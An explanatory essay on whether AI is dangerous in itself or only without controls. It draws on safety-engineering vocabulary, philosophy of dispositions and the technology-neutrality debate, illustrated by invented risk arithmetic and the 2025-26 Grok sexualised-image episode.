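# Is AI Dangerous, or Only Dangerous Without Controls?

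## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Many people hold that artificial intelligence (AI) is not dangerous in itself. On this view, AI does harm only when somebody misuses it or when it fails in a setting without proper controls, so the concern should be the people and rules around it. The economist Daron Acemoglu summarized this view in *The AI Safety Debate Is All Wrong* (2024), an essay for the opinion service Project Syndicate. He wrote that any technology can serve good or bad ends and that "what ultimately matters is who controls it", along with what those people want and which regulations bind them. He gave the example of a driver who used a car as a weapon at the white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017. He thought no amount of safety research would have prevented the attack.

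Acemoglu drew an alarming conclusion from the claim, though it can sound reassuring. Cars kill people, yet most people live with them contentedly because brakes, driving licences and traffic law exist. Acemoglu asked readers to picture the year before artificial general intelligence, by which he meant a superintelligence that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. He stipulated that no AI system acts for itself before then, so people still control some very capable machines during that year. He called these people Corporation X. They could use the machines to destroy democracy deliberately, or they could damage it unintentionally, for instance by enriching themselves until inequality exceeded what democracy can bear. Guardrails inside the models would not stop them, because Corporation X can use its own technology however it likes. Acemoglu therefore called for much stronger institutions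 to rein in technology companies, and for democratic and civic action to hold governments that control AI to account.

Most current AI systems are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a programmer. They include chatbots, which answer in text; image generators, which turn written descriptions into pictures; agents, which use software tools to take a series of actions, such as creating files or browsing the web, with little human direction; and the software that drives vehicles. At least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the scientific evidence by more than 100 experts.

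### Harm, hazard and risk

The basic vocabulary comes from safety engineering. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set it out in *Safety aspects* (2014), a standards guide that engineers know as Guide 51. It defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. AI calls for a wider meaning, since a biased hiring program can do harm without physically injuring anyone, and Acemoglu's main fear is for democracy. This report therefore uses *harm* to mean actual damage to people, property, rights or institutions. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, whether or not it ever causes any. *Risk* is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity.

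A drum of strong acid in a locked store is always a hazard, because acid can burn skin and eyes. If it burns somebody, the burn is the harm. The risk combines how likely a burn is with how bad it would be, so it is small while the door is locked and the store is empty. Guide 51 splits the likelihood into three parts: whether people come into contact with the hazard, whether something then goes wrong, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm.

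A *control* is any technical, organisational or legal measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, lists the usual controls for a small chemical store in *Storing chemical products (small scale)*: admit only authorised people with the right training, keep acids away from alkalis, stand bottles in a lipped tray to catch spills, and keep an eye-wash and a spill kit to hand. Swansea University's *Safe Storage and Labelling of Chemicals* (2025) requires a lock for chemicals that staff keep outdoors. Locks and training reduce the chance that someone comes into contact with the acid, while an eye-wash reduces the chance that contact leads to injury.

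A control can be in place and still not work. ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management, notes under its definition of "control" that controls may not always have the effect people intend or assume. The European Union Agency for Railways reproduces the definition and note in its glossary entry *Control*.

*Inherent risk* is the risk before anyone applies controls, and *residual risk* is what remains afterwards. Suppose the acid stands on an open shelf and, to use invented numbers, there is a one in two chance each year that someone handles it carelessly. One careless handling in five ends in a splash, and half of all splashes cause a burn. The chance of a burn in a given year is then 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/2, or one in 20. Now the owner locks the store and trains the staff, which cuts the chance of careless handling to one in 20, and installs an eye-wash, so that only a quarter of splashes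 cause a burn. The chance of a burn falls to 1/20 × 1/5 × 1/4, or one in 400. The controls have made a burn twenty times less likely without making the acid any less corrosive.

Guide 51 states that every product carries hazards and therefore some residual risk, which is the risk that remains after controls are applied. It defines *safety* as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on a society's values at the time. The guide discourages the word "safe" because the public tends to take it as a promise that no danger remains. It recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

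The same terms apply to AI. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) gave the example of a hazard in which a language model (the kind of model behind a chatbot) writes biased text that disproportionately harms or benefits different groups. She rated the severity as critical, because such text could contribute to physical or mental injury to several people, and the likelihood as occasional, meaning between one in a thousand and one in ten. Both ratings are sample entries that show how the method works, not measurements.

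### Misuse and accident

Fields define "hazard" differently. According to *AI Hazard Management* (2023), the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262-1 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm that comes from a malfunction. Assuming the car at Charlottesville worked as designed, it presented a hazard under Guide 51's definition but not under this one. The narrower definition suits engineers whose job is to stop brakes from failing, but using it for AI would exclude harm that occurs without a malfunction, which is half of the subject.

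*Misuse* is a person's use of an AI system to do harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write scam emails. An *accident* is harm from an AI system that behaves in a way neither its developer nor its user intended, as when an agent deletes files without being asked to. Bengio and colleagues make much the same distinction, using the terms "malicious use" and "malfunction".

Writers on AI normally reserve the word "misuse" for people who mean harm, and it has that sense in the argument below. Product engineers use it more broadly. The ISO/IEC definition covers any use that the supplier did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour, including that of children and elderly people. Under that definition, a cleaner who pours concentrate into an unlabelled bottle is misusing the product, even with no wish to hurt anyone.

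The definition of accident depends on what people intended, and intentions can be vague. Khlaaf gives the example of an automated car instructed to get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to speed up, slow down or corner at more than two metres per second squared. The car could follow the instruction and break the safety requirement in the same manoeuvre. Khlaaf objects that AI developers have tended to assume that a system does no harm if it does what they meant. If the car caused a crash this way, whether it counted as an accident would depend on how much detail one reads into the designers' intention. Presumably they did not want other drivers to swerve, but they may never have thought about it.

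### Where controls act

"Control" has two other meanings in this debate that are easy to confuse with the one above. When Acemoglu asks who controls AI, he means who owns and directs it. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. A company can have both kinds of control over its model while putting hardly any controls on it.

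Controls are easiest to sort by where they act. The AI examples below all come from Bengio and colleagues, and the right-hand column gives a rough counterpart from the acid store.

| Where the control acts | Example for AI | Counterpart for the acid |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Developers train a chatbot to refuse requests for help with causing harm | A weaker acid that still does the job |
| The service that offers the model | A filter checks what users type and what the model returns, and blocks harmful text | A container that reseals properly |
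| The organisation using it | An employee reviews and approves an automated system's actions before it carries them out | Entry only for trained, authorised staff |
| The place where harm would be done | Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous genetic sequences | Gloves, goggles and an eye-wash |
| The law | California's SB 53 obliges AI developers to be open about their safety frameworks and to report incidents | The Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002 |

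A *safeguard* is a control that developers build into a model or the service that offers it. A *downstream defence* is a control outside the AI system, at the place where harm would be done. DNA screening is a downstream defence, because a would-be poisoner who got instructions from a chatbot would still have to get an order past the supplier. An email filter is another, and it can catch a scam whether a person or a machine wrote it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues for relying on downstream defences because they spread protection across society, whereas trying to stop dangerous models from spreading depends on a single chokepoint.

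Unlike the other controls in the table, law reduces harm by changing what people do, either by requiring someone to install one of those controls or by threatening to punish whoever does the harm. Law matters most to Acemoglu because Corporation X owns its model and runs its service, so it can switch off the controls in the first two rows whenever they are inconvenient. Rules that other people make and enforce are harder for it to remove.

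Engineers have their own ranking of safety measures, by type. ISO/IEC put inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, because a design change is likely to keep working, while guards can fail, people can bypass them, and users may ignore instructions. Applied to AI, this ranking separates measures that the first row of the table groups together. A developer who removes dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, changes the design. Training the model to refuse is closer to adding a guard, since the model may still contain the dangerous knowledge.

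### The argument in numbered steps

With these terms in hand, the reassuring version of the claim runs as follows.

1. AI does harm only through misuse or accident.
2. Misuse and accident do serious harm only where proper controls are missing.
3. Proper controls are, or will be, in place.

So AI poses little danger.

The conclusion is about residual risk, so someone who argues this way can grant that AI would be very dangerous without controls, just as the owner of the acid store can grant that acid burns. Premise 1 excludes structural risk, which arises from how a technology changes incentives and competition. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) distinguishes this kind of risk from both misuse and accident. Premises 2 and 3 both depend on the word "proper", which can mean anything from controls that meet the current standard to controls that actually prevent the harm.

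The worried version keeps the first two premises and denies the third.

1. AI does harm only through misuse or accident.
2. Misuse and accident do serious harm only where proper controls are missing.
3. Proper controls are not in place.

So AI is dangerous now.

Acemoglu's essay is closer to this second version, though he mainly wants controls on the owners of AI and expects little from controls inside it. The worried version also needs a premise that the list leaves out, that serious harm is likely where controls are missing. Under premise 2, serious harm requires a gap in the controls, but a gap doesn't necessarily lead to serious harm, just as an unlocked acid store may go for years without burning anyone. People who reason this way usually take the extra premise for granted.

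The two versions share two of their three premises, so people on opposite sides can agree about what AI is and how it does damage, and disagree only about the state of the controls. They may not disagree even about that, because the reassuring premise uses the words "are, or will be". Someone who thinks the controls are missing today but will arrive in time can accept the worried conclusion for now and the reassuring one for later.

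## What it means to say AI is dangerous unless controlled

People phrase the idea behind both arguments in two similar ways that differ in meaning. "AI is dangerous only without controls" means that proper controls are enough to prevent serious harm from AI. This is premise 2. "AI is dangerous unless controlled" means that controls are needed because serious harm is likely without them. This is the premise that the worried version leaves out. Either claim can be true without the other. A campfire in a drought is dangerous if nobody watches it, and may be dangerous even if somebody does. A good lock is enough to keep children safe from a garden shed, but most sheds would do them no serious harm without one. People who say either sentence about AI mostly seem to believe both, so "the conditional" will refer to both claims until the difference matters.

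### Truism, reassurance or warning

By itself, the claim that AI is dangerous unless controlled is close to a truism, because the same is true of electricity, surgery, aircraft and nearly everything else powerful enough to be useful. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, applied much the same idea to factories. They wrote that processes for transforming materials are dangerous only when they produce high energy or toxins and nobody adequately controls the release, but also that plants refining oil at high temperatures are inherently more dangerous than plants making teddy bears or bonbons. These statements are compatible, because a refinery can be safe with the right controls and still have far more to control. Saying that AI is like any other technology, dangerous unless controlled, therefore leaves open whether it is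 more like the refinery or the teddy-bear factory.

The answer may also depend on the type of harm. Leveson and colleagues insisted that a comparison of risks must name the hazard, because a likelihood means little without a specified outcome. A chatbot could pose a serious risk of fraud but a trivial risk of house fires.

Some people use the claim that AI is dangerous unless controlled as reassurance, because controls exist, while others use it to urge action, because controls are needed. Two neighbours who live beside a refinery might likewise agree that it is dangerous unless controlled. One might stay because she has read that inspectors tested the pressure-relief valves last month and found them sound, while the other moves away because he has read that half the valves were stuck. They accept the same claim but act differently because they believe different things about the valves.

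With AI, the reassurance likewise depends on premise 3, that proper controls are or will be in place, and the warning depends on denying it. The warning is also a call to act, so it depends on a judgment that preventing the harm is worth the effort and expense. None of these claims follows from the conditional, but a speaker can easily imply them by tone of voice.

### What counts as a proper control

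Suppose a chatbot's safeguards block 99 out of 100 requests for scam emails, but the hundredth gets through and a pensioner loses her savings. A defender of premise 2 can reply that the controls weren't proper, since proper ones would have stopped the email. The defender can give the same reply after any harm, however good the controls were. If a control counts as proper only when no serious harm follows, premise 2 is true by definition, so no event could prove it false and it gives no information about AI.

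Philosophers had this problem when they tried to define fragility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains. A natural definition is that a fragile thing would break if struck under standard conditions. But it is hard to specify those conditions without excluding every case in which the thing survived. Critics say the definition then means only that a fragile thing, if struck, would break "unless it didn't break". Some philosophers have tried to specify the conditions so that the definition keeps its content, and a defender of premise 2 has to do the same for "proper".

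The sociologist Charles Perrow admitted to a similar problem in his theory of industrial accidents. He held that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues reproduce, he conceded that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. For example, a theorist might assume that air traffic control must be loosely coupled because it has few accidents, then look for evidence of that. Inferring the quality of AI controls from the absence of disasters is circular in the same way.

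Leveson and colleagues avoided the problem by examining the design directly. Engineers deliberately made air traffic control loosely coupled by dividing the airspace into separate sectors, limiting the handovers between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes in time. An inspector can check all of these features without knowing whether a plane has ever crashed.

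"Proper" needs a testable definition too. Suppose a regulator calls a chatbot's fraud controls proper if the service refuses at least 99 of 100 scam requests in a fixed test and closes offenders' accounts within a day. The regulator predicts that no service meeting this standard will contribute to more than $1 million of fraud in the coming year. The prediction would be false if a service that met the standard contributed to $5 million of fraud, but not if the service had refused only 80 of the requests, because its controls would have fallen short of the standard. The prediction covers only fraud over one year, so it is a much smaller claim than premise 2, but people can check whether it is true.

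The claim that AI is safe under a given set of controls will probably turn out false now and then. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, described a similar problem in computer security. Experts set goals in advance, but an attacker "steps outside" the model of attack behind those goals and causes harm even though the system met all of them. The experts then add a goal. This is sensible, provided that they record the failure as a failure, but they can't rewrite the standard afterwards and claim that the old one was never the proper one.

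Herley's main result is that observation can refute the claim that a security measure is enough, but not the claim that it is needed. A break-in shows that a system was insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because a break-in may still come later. One system that had the measure and was broken into anyway is therefore enough to refute the first claim. Refuting the second would take a system that lacks the measure and will never be broken into, and nobody can observe that a break-in will never happen. Herley had used a six-character, lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that record does not refute the claim that such passwords are insecure.

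The same asymmetry applies to the two sentences about AI. "AI is dangerous only without controls" means that controls are enough, so once someone has specified the controls, a single serious harm with them in place can refute it. "AI is dangerous unless controlled" means that controls are needed, and if it predicts only that uncontrolled AI will do serious harm someday, no number of years without such harm can refute it. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* raises the same difficulty about Perrow's theory, since a past without accidents does not rule out a future one. Anyone who issues the warning should therefore give a date by which they expect serious harm, and anyone who offers the reassurance should say which controls they consider enough.

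Herley argued that when a warning has no date, precautions can only accumulate, because each newly discovered or imagined attack is a reason to add a measure and no observation is a reason to drop one. Useless measures stay in place, and nobody can rank the measures by importance. This is a weakness of open-ended warnings about AI, but it doesn't make them wrong. Herley also pointed out that finding a way to do something often matters more than proving it is the only way. A regulator can ask whether a control is enough to keep a given harm below a given level without settling whether another control would have worked as well.

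### A packed glass is still fragile

Specifying the controls does not settle whether AI is dangerous "in itself". A system that does no harm under good controls could be described as dangerous but well controlled, or as not dangerous at all. Philosophers have written a lot about this kind of question, often using the example of what makes a drinking glass fragile.

Fragility is a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A thing can have a disposition without ever showing it, so a glass that stands untouched in a cupboard for fifty years is fragile the whole time. On the simplest account, a thing is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a well-known counterexample, a glass inside protective packing, which would not break if someone struck it now but which most people would still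 call fragile. Philosophers call the packing a *mask* because it stops a blow from breaking the glass without changing the glass itself.

Danger is a disposition to do harm under certain conditions, just as fragility is a disposition to break. If a language model could explain how to make a poison, a filter that blocks the explanation may greatly reduce the residual risk, but the model keeps its tendency to explain, as a glass stays fragile when it is packed.

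Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reject this account of the glass. They argue that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck *without packing*, which is a different disposition. A defender of AI could likewise say that a model behind a filter has no tendency to do harm when misused, only a tendency to do harm when misused without the filter. In *On dispositional masks*, Turyn objects that people never describe dispositions so exactly and couldn't, because the list of possible masks to exclude is endless. The dispute matters less for judging risk than it might seem, because both sides agree about what would happen if someone removed the packing.

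Turyn more usefully distinguishes the glass from the glass together with its bubble wrap. The glass has a masked disposition to break, but the wrapped bundle has no such disposition. "AI" is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean a model or the whole service that a company builds around it, including filters. "This AI is not dangerous" may be true of the service and false of the model inside, and two people can argue about it without noticing that one means the service and the other means the model.

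Philosophers also disagree about whether every disposition is intrinsic, meaning that it depends only on what the thing is like inside. Park reports that Mark Johnston, George Molnar and David Lewis hold this view, whereas Jennifer McKitrick argues that some dispositions depend on surroundings. If danger is intrinsic, two identical copies of a model are equally dangerous wherever they run. If it can depend on surroundings, a copy on a fraudster's laptop may be dangerous while an identical copy in a company's filtered service is not. Even on the intrinsic view, harm may take two parties. Lewis observes in *Finkish Dispositions* that dispositions can come in pairs, with two things jointly producing the response. So even if AI needs a misuser to do a certain kind of harm, it may still contribute a dangerous disposition of its own.

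Masks also come in degrees. Turyn gives the example of bubble wrap that cuts a glass's chance of breaking from 100% to 10%. Turyn concludes that the wrap is a mask whether the glass breaks, survives or never leaves the shelf. If a break meant that the wrap was never a mask, nobody could tell whether a glass had a mask until after someone dropped it, and the word would be useless for prediction. The same reasoning supports fixing the meaning of "proper" in advance. A filter that stops nine scams in ten is a control, with a measurable strength, even when the tenth gets through.

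### Masking a danger and removing it

Using a steel cup instead of packing a glass is a change of design. The engineers' ranking of safety measures put such changes above guards. Leveson and colleagues count protection systems and redundancy (backup parts that take over when others fail) among the least effective and most costly ways to design for safety, and eliminating the hazard as the most effective and usually the cheapest. Backups can fail together, and they can lead people to take more risks. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a second rubber seal behind the first in its booster joints. The failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second, and confidence in the pair had helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather.

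However, removing a danger can make a system less useful. Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that designs with simpler interactions and looser coupling are often less efficient and may not do the job. For AI the loss can be large, because the dangerous ability and the useful one are sometimes the same. A model that could not write a persuasive email would be no use to a charity asking for donations or to a fraudster. Developers can remove a danger without losing much usefulness only where few honest users want the ability behind it.

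It is also harder to tell whether a disposition has been masked or removed in a model than in a glass. A filter is separate from the model it guards, but training a model to refuse changes the model's own parameters, so the mask, if it is one, is inside the model. Philosophers disagree about whether something within an object can mask its dispositions. Choi denies that it can. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* proposes two features of dispositions that might explain why inner interference seems absurd in some cases and plausible in others. Turyn offers drunkenness as a plausible case, since it is a state of the drinker's own body that interferes with what the drinker can do.

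We can test this in practice, without settling the philosophical question, by asking how much work it would take to bring the harmful behaviour back. If a little extra training gets a model to give instructions for making a poison again, the model had the ability all along and its refusals were hiding it. If someone would have to teach the model the chemistry from the beginning, the developer had removed the ability or never put it there.

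The difference between controlling a danger and removing it matters most when someone can take the controls off. The risk then returns to its inherent level, or near it, however low it was before. A low residual risk therefore depends on the controls, the people who can remove them and their reasons for leaving them on. In Acemoglu's example, Corporation X owns both the AI and its controls. Controls on a service also protect only that service, and people can run copies of any open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) elsewhere. If the developer removes a danger from the model itself, it stays removed in every copy until someone puts it back.

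### The arithmetic of partial coverage

On one account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, from David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, a thing is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which someone strikes it. This allows for degrees, since one glass can break in more of the cases than another. The difficulty is to say which cases count and how much weight each should get. For AI controls, a simple version of the sum divides the cases into those where a control applies and those where it does not:

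P(harm) = P(harm given control) × coverage + P(harm given no control) × (1 − coverage)

P is probability, and *coverage* is the share of uses the control applies to. The gap between the two probabilities reflects the control's *effectiveness*, or how much it reduces risk where it applies.

Suppose people make 10,000 attempts to use chatbots for fraud (all numbers here are invented). Where a control applies, 0.5% of attempts end in harm, compared with 10% where none does. Controls cover 90% of chatbot use, and at first the would-be fraudsters are spread across chatbots in the same proportions as everyone else. The 9,000 attempts on controlled chatbots then produce 45 harms, and the 1,000 on uncontrolled ones produce 100. Overall, 1.45% of attempts end in harm, and about 69% of the harm comes from the uncontrolled chatbots.

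| Invented scenario | Attempts under control | Harm rate with control | Harm rate without | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 0.5% | 10% | 1.45% |
| Control made ten times stronger | 90% | 0.05% | 10% | 1.045% |
| Coverage raised to 99% | 99% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.595% |
| Half the would-be misusers on uncontrolled chatbots | 50% | 0.5% | 10% | 5.25% |

Making the control ten times stronger removes less than a third of the harm. Even a perfect control would leave the rate at 1%, because the uncontrolled tenth would still produce 100 harms. Raising coverage from 90% to a little over 94% would reduce harm as much as the tenfold improvement, and raising coverage to 99% would reduce harm considerably more.

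Coverage matters more than strength only up to a point. With these numbers, once coverage passes about 95%, the controlled chatbots account for most of the remaining harm because they receive nearly all the attempts. At 99% coverage, a control ten times stronger would cut the overall rate from 0.595% to about 0.15%. Whether coverage or strength matters more therefore depends on where the remaining harm comes from. A developer that reports only how well its own safeguards perform provides just one of the three numbers needed to calculate the overall rate.

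The formula also leaves out severity. If the worst attempts are concentrated on the uncontrolled chatbots, those chatbots account for more than 69% of the risk, even though they still account for 69% of the harms by number.

The last row of the table drops the assumption that fraudsters are spread across chatbots in the same way as other users. A fraudster whom one chatbot refuses can try another. Suppose fraudsters shift until half of them use uncontrolled chatbots. Of their 10,000 attempts, the 5,000 under control produce 25 harms and the other 5,000 produce 500. Their harm rate is 5.25%, more than three and a half times what it was, even though no control has weakened. That is still about half the 10% rate they would reach with no controls anywhere, so the controls still prevent some harm. But making them ten times stronger would barely help, because the rate would fall only to 5.025%.

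Accidents don't shift in this way, because users don't choose a system with the aim of causing an accident. However, a user who picks an uncontrolled system because it is cheaper or faster also takes on its accident risk. For misuse, the formula should define coverage as the share of would-be misusers who still face the control. If misusers are a small minority of users, that share can fall from 90% to 50% while the control still applies to about 90% of all uses.

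## Misuse: whether the danger lies in the tool or the user

If fraudsters switch chatbots when one refuses them, the danger may seem to lie in the fraudsters rather than the chatbot. People make the same argument about firearms with the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people". The general claim, which philosophers call the *neutrality thesis*, is that technology is neither good nor bad in itself, and only its uses are. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) notes that few philosophers explicitly defend the thesis, while many other people treat it as obvious. One of its examples is the mathematician Hannah Fry, who wrote that GPS "was invented to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas".

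If the thesis is true of AI, people who call a chatbot dangerous may be misplacing the blame. Whether changing the chatbot would also be pointless is a separate question that bears more directly on premise 2.

### Looking for the value in a bridge

The philosopher Joseph Pitt published the best-known defence of the thesis in 2014 and borrowed the gun slogan for his title. Miller reconstructs his argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* as follows. If objects contained values in any interesting sense, people could find those values by examining the objects, but they can't. So objects either contain no values or contain them only in the trivial sense that their designers made choices, as people do in everything.

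One of Pitt's examples was the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. Langdon Winner had argued in 1980 that the planner Robert Moses made them low so that buses could not pass underneath and Black New Yorkers who relied on buses could not reach the beaches. Historians dispute the story, and Miller accepts it only for the sake of argument. Pitt imagined looking at the plans for a bridge and asking where the racism was. The plans give the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and he saw no principled reason to call one number a value and the other a measurement. He also thought people blame technology to avoid responsibility, since machines "don't make you do anything".

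Miller answers that people can find the value by asking what the feature is for. On Miller's principle, an object embodies a value if it needs some physical feature to perform a function that involves the value, and the feature has no other reasonable justification. For example, some city benches have high bars between the seats to stop homeless people from lying down. The value is not trivial either, because objects last. American attitudes to race changed a great deal after Moses, but his bridges went on blocking buses. Miller also points out that people can use the neutrality thesis to avoid responsibility too, as arms dealers do.

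Heyndels finds Miller's objections unconvincing but also rejects neutrality, arguing that a purely physical description of an object leaves out what people made it to do. Heyndels also shows that Pitt's version of the thesis is a strong one, since it holds that no technological object could possibly embody a moral value. A single counterexample would refute it, so Pitt's critics can accept that many tools are neutral. A bench could therefore refute Pitt's thesis without showing whether a chatbot is neutral.

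The historian Melvin Kranzberg took a position between the two in 1986, in what he called his first law: "Technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral." He explained that the same technology can have quite different results depending on the circumstances, and that its effects often go far beyond its immediate purpose. In Schatzberg and Vinsel's *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws* (2018), Schatzberg complains that this amounts to little more than the old idea of unintended consequences. He prefers to read the law as a claim that technology is something humans do, so it carries their values, good and bad. But Kranzberg's own explanation is more useful here, because an image editor that does little harm as a paid program for illustrators may do a lot of harm as a free button beneath everybody's photographs.

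### Blame and danger

Premise 2 concerns how much serious harm people do with AI, and we can measure that without deciding whether a machine has values. Even if Pitt is right that a gun has none, it is still deadlier than a pillow. Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* makes this comparison, granting that people have smothered relatives with pillows but calling guns "much more biased toward killing people". The slogan is plausible as a claim about blame, because a court that tries a murderer has no reason to try the weapon. It is much less plausible as a claim about cause, because someone who wants fewer murders has to ask what the same people would have done with different tools.

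Iba (2014) argues in *All Technology is Value-neutral, but Not Always Beneficial* that critics should direct their complaints at what humans do, not at technology. A critic of AI companies can fully accept this, because humans also design the products and choose their default settings.

The harm from misuse depends on how many people try, how many of them succeed, and how much damage each success does. A tool's design affects all three. Suppose, using invented numbers, that making a humiliating fake photograph of a colleague takes a weekend of learning to use software. Ten people in a city try, five succeed, and each shows the picture to five friends, which makes 25 viewings. Then a company offers a free button that makes the picture in ten seconds and posts it publicly. A thousand people try it, 900 succeed, and 100 people see each picture, which makes 90,000 viewings. The increase comes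 from the tool's design, since the people in the city are no more malicious than before.

Tools can also affect what some people want to do. Miller carried an M-16 rifle during about three years of non-combat military service, and it felt to him like "a heavy broomstick". He contrasts this with Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx. Canada felt like a superhero and knew he would eventually pull the trigger if he kept carrying the gun.

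If the danger lay only in the users, changing the tool but not the users should make little difference to the harm. One company came close to testing this by accident in the winter of 2025–26.

### Grok and other people's photographs

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X at the time. Users can reply to a stranger's post on X and ask Grok's public account to alter the photograph in it, and the altered picture then appears publicly in the thread. According to The Independent, X offered users a feature for editing real photographs on 29 December 2025. Two days later, Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses.

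The number of images Grok made rose about fourteenfold. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, in a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Estimates of how many were sexual vary. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, gave the highest of the three estimates below, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces its figures. The earliest came from the research group AI Forensics, in Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026).

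| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% of 20,000 images |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of 4.4 million, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65% of 4.6 million, or 3.0 million |

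The last two estimates seem to differ mainly because the Times counted only women, while the Center counted everyone. The Times also meant its estimate to be conservative. The Center classed an image as sexual if the person was in a sexual position, wore underwear or swimwear, or was covered in fluid intended to look sexual. According to The Independent, the Center's total included almost two million images of women. That is about 43% of 4.6 million, close to the Times's 41%.

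Sampling error explains almost none of the difference between the two organisations' estimates. The Center's figure of 65% comes from a random sample of 20,000 images, so its sampling error is below one percentage point. Its estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it is extrapolated from 101 such images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Both organisations also used AI models to sort the images, and the models' mistakes add uncertainty.

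None of the three measured consent. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count towards Bouchaud's 53%, though he had obviously agreed to it. Bouchaud also found that one user had asked Grok to put another, a teenager, in an SS uniform, but that picture would not count because she was dressed. In 97.5% of the replies that mentioned Grok, Bouchaud found that the person asking had not written the original post. This is an indirect sign of how often strangers were involved, but it covers questions and other requests as well as image edits.

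### More than the undressing sites

People could already make images like these. The researcher Genevieve Oh compared Grok with the five other leading websites for sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) over 24 hours in early January. She found that Grok was posting about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, while the other sites averaged 79 undressing images an hour (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, Fortune). The comparison is loose because Grok's count included merely suggestive images. But if only a tenth of Grok's images were as bad as those on the other sites, that would still be 670 an hour, more than the other five sites combined, even if each averaged 79.

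This result is hard to explain if the danger lies entirely in the user. X's users had access to those websites before December, but far fewer people used them to undress strangers. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the Times that earlier undressing tools never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. All three are features of the tool or of where its owner made it available.

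The result also shows that whether a tool embodies a value is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. By Miller's principle, a website whose only function is to undress people in photographs embodies a bad value. A general image editor probably doesn't embody one, because people have plenty of innocent reasons to change the clothes in a picture, but it produced far more of the images.

Fashion and publicity clearly contributed to the surge, as well as design. The feature was already available on 29 and 30 December, which were among the Times's nine quiet days, so the big increase followed Musk's post, not the launch. But Musk owns the tool, so the publicity from his post hardly supports the view that only the users were responsible.

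Musk put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told Nolan that the law on liability was murky, because for the first time the platform itself was generating non-consensual pornography on a large scale. Ordinarily one person makes such an image and a platform hosts it, but here the company's software made and published the image after a user typed a sentence.

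### What happened when xAI changed the tool

On 9 January (8 January according to The Times), xAI restricted Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January, X added technical restrictions to stop Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The subscription requirement mainly affected users, by reducing their number and making them easier to identify, while the technical restrictions limited what the tool would do for them.

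AI Forensics measured the images again on 13 and 14 January and found that the share showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026). The timing weakens this as evidence that controls work, because the second restriction arrived only as the measurement was ending and so can explain little of the fall. The paywall would certainly reduce the number of images, but there is no obvious reason for it to reduce the *share* that were sexual, unless paying users wanted different pictures. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, told Nolan that many of the accounts making explicit images of her already belonged to verified users.

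So either xAI had changed something before it announced the second restriction, as AI Forensics suspected, or users had changed what they were asking for. The craze may have been fading anyway. Several governments had opened investigations, which could have scared off some users, and Indonesia had blocked access to Grok, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. The before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes.

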